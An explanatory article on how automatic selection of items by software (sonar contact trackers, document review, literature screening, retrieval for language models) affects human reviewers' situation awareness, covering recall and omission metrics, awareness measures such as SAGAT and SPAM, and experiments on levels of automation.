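# Operator situation awareness and human review of automatically selected items

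## What changes when a machine selects the items

A ship's sonar operator once judged every contact on the display, meaning any sound or echo that might come from an object in the water. Today software often picks out the contacts that look like vessels, and the operator checks those. Radiologists work in much the same way with scans, lawyers with the documents in a lawsuit, and medical researchers with the thousands of abstracts that a literature search returns. Some armed forces use software to propose targets, which an officer approves or rejects.

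In each case a machine chooses which items from a larger set to track, mark or pass to a person. This choice is called automatic selection. A relevant item is one that the review is meant to find, whether or not the machine selected it. Two fields study this arrangement. Specialists in human factors, the study of people at work with machines, ask how well the person understands what is going on. Specialists in information retrieval, the science behind search engines, ask how much of the relevant material a search has found. Anyone setting up a review needs to ask both questions, because a person can check every selected item correctly without knowing what the machine left out.

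### What stays in view

Selection tools differ in what they let the person see. Tracking software joins successive detections of one object into a single symbol with a course and a speed. If the raw echoes stay on the display behind the symbols, the operator can still spot a contact that has no symbol. Marking draws a box around some items, or colours them, and leaves the others on the screen, although attention tends to go to the marked items. Filtering shows only the selected items. Ranking sorts the whole set from most to least likely to be relevant, but it works as a filter for a reviewer who starts at the top and runs out of time after 1,000 items, because that reviewer never sees the rest.

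Lawyers have long used filters without thinking of them as automation. Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, reserve the term technology-assisted review for software that categorises or ranks all the documents in a collection. They distinguish it from culling, in which a legal team removes documents based on date, search terms or whose files they came from before anyone reads them. Later review can't find the documents that culling removed, and they complain that quality checks all too often cover only the documents that remain. A firm can measure its reviewers carefully and never check the keyword search that removed most of the collection. An assessment of a review should therefore cover every stage that removes items, including those that people don't call automatic.

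Some of these stages are now hard to see. In retrieval-augmented generation, software fetches a few passages from a large collection, and a language model uses them to write its answer. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, treat the fetching as another filter, because a passage that the software fails to fetch never reaches the model. A person who checks the answer against the fetched passages also sees only what the software selected.

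### Levels of awareness and stages of automation

Situation awareness is knowing what is present in a changing situation, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, formally defined the term in 1988, and most later work uses her model, which has three levels. Perception is noticing the things that matter and their current state, as when a ship's operator sees a faint contact to the north-east. Comprehension is understanding what they mean for the task. For example, the operator concludes from the contact's slow, wandering course that it is a trawler with its nets out. Projection is foreseeing what comes next, such as that the trawler will cross the ship's bow in ten minutes unless one of them turns.

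Comprehension and projection depend on perception. If the software omits the trawler and the display hides whatever the software omits, the operator has no awareness of the trawler at any level and does not notice that anything is missing. The operator may understand every selected contact correctly and still be wrong about the overall situation at sea. Selection can also help, because a person faced with 300 contacts may have no time to make sense of any of them. A good selection frees attention for comprehension and projection.

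Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens supplied the usual map of what a machine can take over in 2000. They divided the work into four stages:

- Information acquisition is the sensing and registering of data, such as the sound that underwater microphones pick up.
- Information analysis draws inferences from the data, for instance that a sound comes from a ship's propeller.
- Decision selection chooses what to do about it, such as turning or holding course.
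- Action implementation carries the choice out, as an autopilot does when it moves the rudder.

The degree of automation is how much of this work the machine does, and it can be high at one stage and low at another. For the items it selects, a tool automates the first two stages and leaves the decisions to people. When it withholds an item, it completes all four stages without a person: it senses the item, classifies it as irrelevant, decides that nobody will see it, and carries out that decision.

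### Ten thousand items

In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 items, 100 are relevant. A machine selects 1,000 items, including 90 of the relevant ones.

| | Selected | Unselected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not relevant | 910 | 8,990 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of all relevant items that the machine found, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of selected items that are relevant, here 90 of 1,000, or 9%. The omitted items are the 10 relevant items that the machine did not select. The elusion rate is the share of unselected items that are relevant, here 10 of 9,000, or about 0.11%. Elusion is a term from document review. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, a help page for document-review software, lists it alongside recall, precision and richness. Richness is the share of the whole collection that is relevant,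 here 1%.

A precision of 9% sounds very poor but is fairly ordinary. Grossman and Cormack report that even after culling, the irrelevant documents in a legal review often outnumber the relevant ones ten to one. A low elusion rate can look reassuring when it should not, because missed items that are a small share of the pile they sit in may still be a large share of everything worth finding. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that if only 1% of a collection is relevant, a guarantee that missed relevant items make up no more than 0.5% of the whole collection is compatible with a recall of just 50%.

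The table also assumes a fixed set of items, which real reviews may lack. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the rules on AI in the New York courts, observes that recall and precision suit document review because the collection is closed and countable. A legal brief drafted by a language model has no such collection, so there is no total against which to measure its omissions. A sonar picture falls in between, since new contacts keep arriving and one vessel may produce several contacts.

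The other assumption, that everyone agrees on which 100 items are relevant, will not hold. Grossman and Cormack estimate from earlier retrieval research that if two competent reviewers each pick 100 documents as relevant, they will probably have only about 67 in common, and that a third reviewer would reduce the number on which all agree to about 45. Which 10 items count as omitted therefore depends partly on who judges relevance.

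### Wrong selections and omitted items

A reviewer sees each of the 910 wrong selections and can set it aside as irrelevant, but nothing in the selection shows that 10 items are missing. Williams describes the same difference in legal drafting. A lawyer who looks up a citation can discover that the case does not exist, but nothing in a draft shows that it overlooks a controlling precedent. To find the precedent, the lawyer has to redo the research that the tool was meant to save.

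Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that reviewing the selected items more carefully cannot guarantee a tighter upper limit on how many relevant items the machine omitted. Suppose reviewers label all 1,000 selected items correctly. They would see the same thing whether none of the 9,000 unselected items were relevant or all of them were, so any limit they guarantee must allow for all 9,000. The proof concerns guarantees that hold for any pattern of relevance, and people usually know a little more than that. A team whose machine found 90% of the relevant items in a similar collection last year has some reason to expect the same again, but someone had to check unselected items last year to learn that figure.

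The hidden loss can be very large. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) offers recommendations for testing language models that screen studies for systematic reviews, which try to gather all the research on a question. It defines lost evidence as the share of relevant papers that a model misses, or 100% minus recall. Across 54 sets of classifications covering three reviews, lost evidence ranged from 14% to 100%, and in 46 of the 54 sets the model missed more than half of the relevant papers. One of the models had only three billion parameters and did extremely badly throughout. Current models are far stronger, so these percentages are a poor guide to how a screening tool would perform in late 2026. But a team could still check every paper a model selected without suspecting a large loss.

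Wrong selections still matter. A machine that selects all 10,000 items has a recall of 100% and saves nobody any work. *LLM4SCREENLIT* lets the people who will bear the consequences decide how to weigh missed items against wrong selections, because a broad scoping survey can tolerate missing studies better than a formal review can. Both that paper and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari count a wrong selection as wasted effort, which assumes that the reviewer catches it. If an officer approves a wrongly proposed military target, people may die. Checking the selected items can reveal wrong selections but not missed items. Which mistake does more harm is a separate question, and the answer varies from one use to the next.

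People also miss things when they scan everything by hand, so the asymmetry is not an argument for going back to that. A tired reader of 10,000 documents could easily miss more than 10 of the 100 that matter. Grossman and Cormack cite experiments in which some forms of technology-assisted review, using the software of the 2010s, beat exhaustive manual review on both accuracy and cost. Manual review does have one advantage, since a second look at all the documents may find what the first missed, while a second look at a filtered selection cannot find what the filter left out.

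### The machine's mistakes and the person's

A miss occurs when the machine fails to select a relevant item, and a false alarm occurs when it selects an irrelevant one. The invented set contains 10 misses and 910 false alarms before anyone reviews it. Human factors researchers use the terms "omission error" and "commission error" for mistakes made by the person. A person makes an omission error by failing to notice or act on something because the machine did not signal it, and a commission error by accepting a wrong selection or recommendation.

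Suppose the software draws no box around a submarine's trace that is plainly visible on the display, and the operator, who has got into the habit of looking only at boxes, overlooks it. The software has made a miss, and the operator has made an omission error. If the software draws a box around a whale and the operator therefore reports it as a submarine, the software has made a false alarm and the operator a commission error. If the software used a filter instead of boxes, the submarine's trace would never have reached the display. It then makes little sense to blame the operator, who had nothing to notice, and the responsibility moves to whoever chose the filter and decided how to test it.

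Reviewers can also reject items that the machine selected correctly. This misjudgement fits neither term, but it lowers the recall of the whole review. If the reviewer in the example wrongly rejects 9 of the 90 relevant items, recall drops to 81%. Reviewing only the selected items cannot raise recall above the machine's 90%.

Different fields use these terms differently. Williams uses "commission" and "omission" for faults in the machine's output (an invented citation and an overlooked precedent, respectively), which are closer to what this terminology calls false alarms and misses. Readers who move between the legal and human factors literature have to check each time whether the author means the machine's error or the human reviewer's.

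The worry that automation leaves people with monitoring, which they do badly, goes back to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including watching the machine. Vigilance experiments had already found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can take over the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for operators to check that a computer is doing a job properly when it was installed because it does that job better than they do.

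Her argument only partly fits the review of selected items. The operator she had in mind sat for hours with almost nothing to do, while a reviewer with 910 wrong selections to weed out is busy all day and can often settle a doubtful document by reading it. The half-hour limit applies much better to monitoring the 9,000 unselected items, where only one in 900 is relevant. Later researchers named the problems people have in that position. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have only been monitoring perform poorly once the automation fails. Complacency is checking too little, and automation bias is relying on the machine's output instead of searching for oneself. Monitoring gets harder as the machine improves. If the same 1,000 selections included 99 of the 100 relevant items, a person checking the rest would read 9,000 items to find the one relevant item left.

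## Specifying and measuring what the operator must know

A test of an officer's awareness will reveal an overlooked contact only if it includes a question about that contact. Evaluators must therefore list what an operator needs to know before they measure anything, and they must base that list on the job rather than on the machine's output.

### From goals to a list of requirements

The usual way to draw up the list is goal-directed task analysis. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, a guide for people who test military equipment, describe it as a set of structured interviews with experts in the job. The analyst establishes the operator's goals, then the decisions that each goal involves, and then the information that each decision requires at the levels of perception, comprehension and projection. For a ship's officer,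 one branch of the result might look like this:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Avoid collisions |
| Decision | Does any vessel require a change of course in the next 20 minutes? |
| Perception | Position, course and speed of every vessel close enough to matter |
| Comprehension | Which vessels are fishing or at anchor, and which are on a converging course |
| Projection | How close each will come to the ship, and when |

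The decision concerns any vessel, so the requirements cover every vessel within reach, whether or not the software marks it. An analyst who starts from the display will ask what the officer needs to know about each symbol, and the list will omit contacts that have no symbol. Expert interviews can lead to the same omission if the experts have used the tool for years and have come to think of the marked contacts as all the traffic. It helps to ask them how they would make the decision with the tool switched off.

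An officer who uses the tool must also know what it looks for and in which conditions it fails, in order to judge when to search the raw display. If a tracker drops anything moving at less than two knots, it will drop a drifting yacht, and an officer who knows this can look for one.

Document review requires different knowledge. The lawyer in charge has to decide whether the search can stop, which means knowing which files the software could not read, what the team culled beforehand, and roughly how many relevant documents remain. Nobody has to remember where 9,000 unselected documents are. The collection also doesn't change, so timed questions about a changing situation are of little use. The methods below suit sonar, radar, air traffic and similar work much better.

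Green and colleagues warn that the analysis takes a lot of time, though they consider it crucial for any measure tailored to a particular job. Loft, Morrell and Huf (2013), in *Using the situation present assessment method to measure situation awareness*, carried it out with expert submariners and based both their questions and their simulation on the results. Their participants had to decide by fixed rules whether to engage enemy vessels. Basing the questions and the simulation on the same analysis keeps the questions close to the decisions that matter, but anything the experts forgot to mention will be missing from both.

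### SAGAT: questions with the display blank

Endsley introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, in 1988. While the operator works in a simulator, the tester freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment and blanks the displays. The operator then answers questions from memory, often starting by marking every contact on an empty map. The operator might also have to say which contact is fishing, or which will pass closest to the ship in the next ten minutes. The simulation resumes after a minute or two.

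The tester compares the answers with the simulator's record of what was there and calculates the share that were correct. For questions about position, the tester decides beforehand how far off a mark on the map can be and still count as correct. Published guidance recommends at least two or three freezes per scenario, at random times and never in the first three minutes, with about 10 to 15 questions per freeze. It also advises against adding up scores across the three levels, because an operator can see every contact and still predict poorly what the contacts will do.

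Blanking the display ensures that the answers reflect what the operator already had in mind. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory. This weakens the objection that blanking tests memory and penalises an operator who sensibly leaves details on the screen and looks them up when needed. The objection is also weak for unselected contacts, because an operator can look up a contact's course only after noticing the contact.

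The questions may distort the results more than the pause does. Nadine Sarter and David Woods objected in 1995 that questions act as cues, changing what the operator recalls and what seems important. This is a serious problem when testing automatic selection, because an operator asked about an unmarked contact at the first freeze will probably watch unmarked contacts for the rest of the session, which would inflate the later scores. The empty map partly solves this, since it covers all the contacts without pointing to any of them. A tester can also compare the first freeze with the later ones to check whether the questions have changed what the operator watches.

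### SPAM: questions with the display visible

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues published in 1995, leaves the task running and the display visible, so it suits work that cannot be paused, such as operating a submarine at sea. The operator receives a signal that a question is waiting, accepts it when the work allows, then reads and answers it, looking at the display if necessary.

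The tester records how long the operator takes to accept a question after the signal, which measures workload, and how long the operator then takes to answer correctly, which measures awareness. An operator who already knows the answer should reply at once, one who knows where to look should take a little longer, and one who has lost track of the situation should have to search for the answer. SPAM therefore gives credit for knowing where to find information, which SAGAT does not.

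SPAM's questions add to the operator's real work, and the operator can put them off until a quiet moment. SPAM may therefore miss the busy periods, when awareness is most likely to suffer. It is also especially difficult to use for unselected items, because a question can reveal that the item exists. An operator who had overlooked a contact north of the sandbank could find it after being asked "What course is the contact north of the sandbank on?" and answer correctly, if slowly. "How many vessels are within five miles?" reveals less. If the software filters contacts off the display altogether, the operator cannot find the right answer by looking, and the response time is uninformative.

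### Comparing the two

Loft, Bowden and colleagues (2015), in *Situation Awareness Measures for Simulated Submarine Track Management*, tried both methods in a simulation of a submarine track manager's job, which is to work out from several displays where other vessels are and what they are doing. Participants watched a tactical display and a history of sonar bearings, and tracked how each contact behaved relative to their own submarine and to landmarks. In each scenario they answered either SAGAT or SPAM questions and rated their workload as they went. Afterwards they completed a longer workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, and rated their own awareness.

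Both SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance beyond what participants' own ratings of awareness and workload could predict, but SAGAT did so on all three scored tasks and SPAM on only some of them. The workload questionnaire predicted performance on some tasks. SAGAT slightly increased the workload participants reported but did not worsen their performance, and SPAM was not disruptive. Loft and colleagues saw a problem for the navy in these results. Defence researchers had favoured SPAM because they would not have to pause exercises at sea to use it, but SPAM did not predict performance on every task.

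They also found that knowledge of past events predicted performance better than knowledge of the present or future. That makes sense for a task that consists of following contacts over time, but it fits poorly with a list of requirements organised around what is there now and what will happen next. A track manager's list should include where each contact has been. If the software picks up a contact late, or drops it and finds it again, the operator may see its current position but lack its history.

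Experts may also respond to the questions quite differently from students. *The Impact of Uncertain Contact Location on Situation Awareness and Performance*, a 2016 study, used SPAM first with university students in a simulation and then with expert submariners working in a real combat system. The students took 2.18 seconds on average to accept a question, and the experts took 20. Experts who took longer to accept also compiled a more accurate tactical picture, perhaps because the better experts put their work before the questions. The time they then took to answer, which is supposed to measure awareness, was not related to the picture's accuracy. Making contact positions uncertain moderately impaired the students' awareness and performance but had no effect on the experts' awareness or the accuracy of their picture, so a navy that tests a new display only on students could easily draw the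 wrong conclusion.

Endsley reviewed the whole literature to compare how often each method detected a difference in awareness where researchers had expected one, for example between two displays. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as prescribed. The figure for SPAM was 64%. She also reported that SPAM harmed performance or increased workload in 6 of the 15 studies that used it, and that SAGAT did neither in any of the 11 studies that checked.

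Endsley invented SAGAT, which is a reason to read her comparison with some care, although the studies she reviewed came from many groups. The count also depends on the expected differences being real. If a new display did nothing for awareness, a measure that found no difference was right. The 2015 submarine experiment suggests the opposite about disruption, since SAGAT disrupted work slightly and SPAM did not. The safest course is to run a few sessions without questions and see whether people work differently.

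In a simulator, SAGAT looks like the better choice. For field trials, Green and colleagues suggest a separate exercise, lasting less than a day, in which testers can pause the action and know exactly what is present. The exercise is somewhat less realistic, but it lets testers check operators' answers.

### Ratings, eye movements and unannounced events

Asking operators how aware they felt is much cheaper. The best-known questionnaire is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART. After a mission, operators rate their understanding of the situation (U), the demand it made on their attention (D) and the attention they had to give (S, for supply). The usual formula is

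SART score = U − (D − S)

An operator who gives SART ratings of 6, 5 and 5 scores 6. If heavier traffic raises the demand rating to 7, the score drops to 4, even if the operator knows exactly as much as before. This is why critics complain that SART largely measures workload. Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis found that SART scores do not predict how well people answer questions about the situation.

Omitted items make this weakness of self-ratings worse, because an operator who doesn't know a contact is missing has no reason to give a low rating. Self-ratings are still useful for checking, against an objective score, whether an operator's confidence matches their knowledge. An operator who has missed half the contacts is a bigger worry if they are very confident than if they are doubtful. Observers can do the rating instead, but they see only behaviour, and an operator who overlooks an unmarked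 contact looks much like one who has checked and dismissed it.

Eye tracking records where a person looks and for how long, without interrupting their task. It is well suited to detecting attentional narrowing, in which an operator concentrates on marked items and neglects unmarked ones. An operator who never looks near the 16 contacts without boxes has very probably not noticed them. Looking at a contact is much weaker evidence that the operator has noticed it, because people can look straight at a faint trace without registering it. Eye tracking also doesn't show how the operator interpreted what they saw.

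In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) examined whether eye movements can also show that a supervisor has disengaged from the task. They asked 12 volunteers to watch an autopilot for about 90 minutes. The screen showed altitude, speed, heading and flap position, all of which fluctuated slightly and constantly. Occasionally, one of them made a larger change lasting three seconds. The volunteer had to notice it, remember whether the previous change had gone up or down, and accept the new one only if it went the same way. The researchers varied the wait between changes from 8 to 92 seconds, assuming that longer waits would make people disengage, and used time on task to study declining vigilance.

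People responded more slowly after longer waits, during which their eyes made fewer jumps and rested longer in one place. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, and, less certainly, their eyelids narrowed. Disengagement and fatigue therefore seem to affect the eyes differently. Telling them apart would be useful, because a tired operator needs a break and a disengaged one may need something to do. But when the researchers used eye movements to predict whether a response would be fast or slow, the best result was 56% correct, which is too close to the 50% expected from guessing to base an alarm on.

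The analysis also left out the trials without a response, about 10% of the total. The study can show that people slowed down, but not what their eyes were doing before they missed a change altogether, which is what someone in charge of a review would most want to know. Ficarella and colleagues call for larger samples, including pilots in flight simulators.

The most direct test is to make something happen and see whether the operator notices. A tester might have a small boat approach unannounced from a direction that the software covers badly, and time the operator's response. Because the tester asks no question, such a probe event gives the operator no hint. It works with the real display and, if it is safe, in the real setting. Seeded items in document review use the same idea. But operators start to expect the events after a few in one session, and a missing response is ambiguous, because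 the operator may not have seen the boat or may have judged it harmless. A short interview afterwards can often settle which. Some of the events also need to involve things that the machine will not select, because if every test contact gets a box, the test measures how quickly people respond to boxes.

Green and colleagues propose a similar method for military trials, using reports that soldiers already have to make. Commanders list the facts they most need, and the tester, who knows the truth, calculates what percentage of those facts the unit reported, how many of the reports were correct and how long they took. The researchers stress that nobody has validated this method yet. Its advantage is that, like recall, it measures performance against everything there was to find, not just what the sensors detected.

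### Why selected and unselected items need separate scores

Suppose that a sonar display shows 24 contacts and that the software marks 8 of them. At a freeze, operators mark on an empty map every contact they can remember. One group has worked with the software and the other without it. The second group never saw any marks, but the tester can still sort its answers by whether the software would have selected the contact. The invented averages are these:

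| | Selected contacts placed | Unselected contacts placed | All contacts placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aided operators | 7 of 8 (88%) | 6 of 16 (38%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Manual operators | 6 of 8 (75%) | 12 of 16 (75%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |

Aided operators know slightly more than manual operators about the selected contacts. Their entire loss of awareness is among the unselected contacts, where they place half as many as manual operators do. A remedy would have to change how operators attend to unselected contacts or how the display shows them. Anyone who saw only the last column would conclude that the software makes operators less aware of all contacts, and might look for a fault in the symbols or the training instead.

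The pooled score also depends on how many contacts the software selects. If it marked 16 of the 24 and operators placed the same proportions as before, the aided group would place 14 selected and 3 unselected contacts, a total of 17, almost matching the manual group's 18. If it marked 20, the aided group would average 19 and outscore the manual group. In all three cases, the aided operators overlook more than 60% of the contacts the software does not mark. A manufacturer could therefore improve the pooled score by making the software mark more contacts, even if operators watched the rest no better.

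The separate score for unselected contacts should itself be split. Most of the 16 may be whales, rocks and distant traffic, which the tool is meant to spare the operator from remembering. If 4 of them are vessels that the software should have marked, operators who score 6 of 16 may have placed all 4 vessels, in which case little is wrong, or none of them, in which case the arrangement is dangerous. The tester should therefore report a separate score for relevant contacts that the software missed, and must use the list of requirements to decide which contacts are relevant before the session.

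The counts are then very small. Missing one more contact lowers a score from 7 of 8 to 6 of 8, and testers can learn almost nothing about an operator from one freeze with 4 omitted vessels. They need many freezes and many operators, and they may have to design scenarios with more omissions than the software would make in real use. They should also count marks placed where there is no contact, because otherwise an operator could score well by scattering marks all over the map.

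### Does awareness predict performance?

Awareness scores are useful mainly if people who score higher also do the job better. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance*, gathered 678 associations between awareness and performance from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure shows that awareness scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in performance. The plausible range for an individual result was −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings people with higher scores might do slightly worse.

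*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer meta-analysis of 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024, describes the association between situation awareness and task performance as moderate and positive. This result is probably closer to that of the earlier meta-analysis than it sounds, since researchers use "weak" and "moderate" loosely. Reviews that favour statistically significant results make the link look stronger than it is because they leave out weak correlations, and critics say Endsley's synthesis does this.

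Some looseness in the link between awareness and performance is to be expected. Green and colleagues describe the link as probabilistic, since an operator who knows about the trawler may still turn the wrong way, and one who has missed it may be lucky. Many studies also measure awareness of things that hardly affect the outcome they score. The link should be tighter for omitted items, since nobody can deliberately report a contact without knowing of it, but neither meta-analysis tested this. Bakdash and colleagues warn that better awareness may not meaningfully improve performance, so a team that sees awareness scores rise after improving a display should still check whether people find more of the relevant items.

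### A label or an explanation?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, raise the more basic objection that human factors relies too much on everyday ideas presented as science. Their main example is complacency, but the criticism extends to situation awareness. They argue that such ideas replace one label with another instead of breaking a large notion down into things that someone could measure, that the ideas cannot be proved wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. The reasoning after an accident can also be circular, because a loss of situation awareness is used to explain why the operator missed a contact, and the missed contact is used as evidence of the loss. Dekker and Hollnagel would have researchers pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to what people observably do.

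In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation against criticism. They cited a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and ratings, and can represent them in computer models. They also argued that the three are distinct from performance, and rejected the charge that claims about them cannot be proved wrong.

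The reply succeeds for awareness measured before the outcome is known. An afternoon in a simulator could refute the claim that "aided operators will place fewer unmarked contacts than manual operators", and the 2015 submarine experiment found that answers to questions predicted performance beyond what self-ratings could. The reply is much weaker for awareness that an investigator infers from a mistake afterwards. The low average correlation also gives the critics some support, because a concept that usually explains a small part of performance is a poor default explanation for a failure. In practice, a tester can satisfy both sides by recording the observation, such as "placed 6 of 16 unmarked contacts", and leaving out the statement that the operator "had poor situation awareness", which adds nothing.

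*Broken components versus broken systems*, a 2015 response to a later article by Dekker, takes a third position, that systems rather than people lose situation awareness. This fits the case of a filter that keeps the 16 unselected contacts off the display. A score of 0 of 16 would then result from the filter, and retraining the operators would not raise it.

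## Deciding how much tracking and selection to automate

A navy that buys a contact tracker must decide how much of the operator's job the tracker will do. The tracker might only join up detections and draw symbols. It might also recommend a classification for each contact, or enter the classification itself and leave the operator to monitor it. Each step saves work. Researchers have studied what operators lose as a result, especially when the software stops working or makes an error.

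### How operators fall out of the loop

An operator who plots contacts by hand decides where to look, takes a bearing, compares it with the last one and judges what the contact is doing. Once a tracker does the plotting, the operator only has to check that the screen looks normal. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe this as a change from planning and choosing responses to scanning information and comparing it with learned expectations. People remember material they have produced themselves better than material they have read (the generation effect), so an operator who did not work out a contact's course is less likely to know it a few minutes later.

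The operator also gets less feedback. Someone steering by hand feels a current pushing the ship, whereas an autopilot corrects for the current and shows a steady heading. Sometimes the display omits the detail that would reveal a mistake. According to Gouraud and colleagues, the pilots of an airliner that crashed at Mont Sainte-Odile in France in 1992 had selected the wrong units for their descent. The units appeared on the selector button but not on the display, and the aircraft descended far more steeply than the pilots intended.

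The operator's picture of the situation deteriorates while the automation works, but this has no visible effect until the automation fails. The operator must then notice the failure and find out what is going on before deciding and acting. The resulting delays and mistakes are called the out-of-the-loop problem. Researchers measure them as return-to-manual performance, usually the share of tasks that operators handle correctly after the failure and the time they take. It matters a lot whether operators know about the failure. If a message announces that the tracker is off, the test measures whether they can still do the job. If the tracker starts misclassifying contacts without warning, the test also measures whether they notice.

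Some steps in this sequence have better support than others. Gouraud and colleagues cite experiments in which air traffic controllers who only watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts, and one in which pilots' minds wandered more when automation left them nothing to do. They suspect that mind wandering is part of the problem, but they can't say whether it causes people to check less or results from checking less. Operators may also lose manual skill over months or years, which an experiment lasting an afternoon can't show.

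### The navigation experiment

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, tested much of the sequence in one experiment. People made navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists, and then the program failed. The experiment compared five levels of control:

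| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Manual | The person decides without help |
| Decision support | The person decides after seeing the program's advice |
| Consensual | The program proposes a choice and acts if the person agrees |
| Monitored | The program chooses and acts unless the person objects |
| Full automation | The program chooses and acts, and the person cannot intervene |

After the automation failed, people who had used full automation took longer to decide than people who had worked manually. Intermediate levels of automation slowed people less. Slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. People using automation had perceived the basic facts about as well as manual users, but they understood less of what the facts meant. Reported workload did not change with the level of automation, so overload is an unlikely explanation. Endsley and Kiris attribute the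 loss of awareness to a shift from active to passive processing. This is an inference, because they varied who made the decisions and did not directly control how people thought, but it fits the results well.

The effects of automation depend on which function the machine takes over. A medium level is therefore not necessarily the safest, although many designers have concluded that it is. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had 30 people perform a control task in which the person, the computer or both could monitor the displays, generate options, select one and carry it out. Having the computer carry out the selected option helped most in normal operation but slowed recovery after a failure. When the computer selected the option, workload fell and awareness rose, but performance improved only slightly. When person and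 computer generated options together, performance was worse than when either did it alone, so sharing a function is not in itself a safe compromise.

### Tracking contacts from a submarine

The experiments most relevant to tracking come from the University of Western Australia, where Shayne Loft and colleagues simulate the job of a submarine track manager. The participants, mostly students, monitor contacts, classify each one by its behaviour, mark the point where it comes closest to the submarine, and dive when necessary.

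*Optimizing the Balance Between Task Automation and Human Manual Control in Simulated Submarine Track Management* (Chen, Visser and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments in which automation gathered and analyzed information but participants made all the decisions. The automation was either always on, switched on and off by participants, or switched on and off according to how busy the task was. Constant automation improved performance and reduced workload. Participant-controlled automation brought smaller benefits, and automation tied to task load brought none. All three versions lowered situation awareness, but none produced a significant return-to-manual deficit.

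With every version of the automation, participants did worse at a task that the software did not help with but that drew on the same information. Someone who no longer works out where the contacts are is poorly prepared for any other task that depends on knowing their positions. A buyer who tests a tracker only on the tasks it automates will not see this decline.

*The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation* (Tatasciore, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) compared software that only gathered and analysed information with software that recommended decisions. The simpler software improved performance moderately but lowered awareness. Recommendations improved performance more, reduced workload, and lowered awareness no more than the simpler software did. Both kinds harmed performance on the unautomated task by similar amounts. Late in the session, the automation either disappeared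 or began giving wrong advice. Participants managed to return to manual control when they knew that either kind of automation had gone, and when the recommendations turned out to be wrong. These results give designers little reason to limit automation to gathering and analysing information.

In their next experiment, reported in *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2021), Tatasciore and colleagues compared manual work with software that recommended classifications and markings and software that carried them out. The software that carried them out did so perfectly until it failed, and it lowered workload. Compared with manual work, it did not measurably harm situation awareness, performance on the unautomated task or performance after a return to manual work. Recommendations also improved performance and lowered workload, but they harmed performance on the unautomated task, perhaps because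 participants spent time checking each one.

When the software then got a classification wrong, participants who had watched it act were less likely to notice than those who had been receiving recommendations. Immediately after the failure, they also classified contacts less accurately than participants who had worked manually throughout. They could still classify contacts themselves, but many didn't realise that they needed to. If a return-to-manual test tells operators that the automation has failed, they can therefore score well despite a serious weakness. The participants had learned the manual task shortly before, so the experiments show little about a track manager who has relied on the tool for two years.

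### Highlighting conflicts or resolving them

A more recent study from the same university, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), gave 204 students an air traffic control task in which they had to keep aircraft at least five nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart. For half of them, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, including pairs that would narrowly miss each other, and the student decided whether to intervene. For the other half, the software sent one of two conflicting aircraft 1,000 feet higher without the student's approval. Both versions dealt with 24 of 30 conflicts and failed on the same six.

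The highlighting is a form of automatic selection with a recall of 80%, and the unselected aircraft stay on the map. When the software missed a conflict, students whose software normally resolved conflicts took an average of 12.1 seconds longer to deal with it than students whose software only highlighted them. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of missed conflicts they resolved. Students with highlighting raised more false alarms and trusted their software less. The expected reduction in workload was not statistically significant. The experiment did not measure awareness and had no group that worked without automation after the practice session, so it can't show how much either version reduced performance or awareness compared with manual control.

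Automating less may keep operators involved but leave them too busy to catch items the software omits. For each point a student's workload rating rose above their own average on a ten-point scale, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict the software missed. Rising fatigue had a similar but weaker effect. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that a system could adjust the automation to the operator's state, but measures of that state are not yet reliable enough. Their 2022 study found that higher trust slowed recovery, while in their 2025 study higher trust was associated with resolving more of the missed conflicts.

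### Autopilot on the bridge

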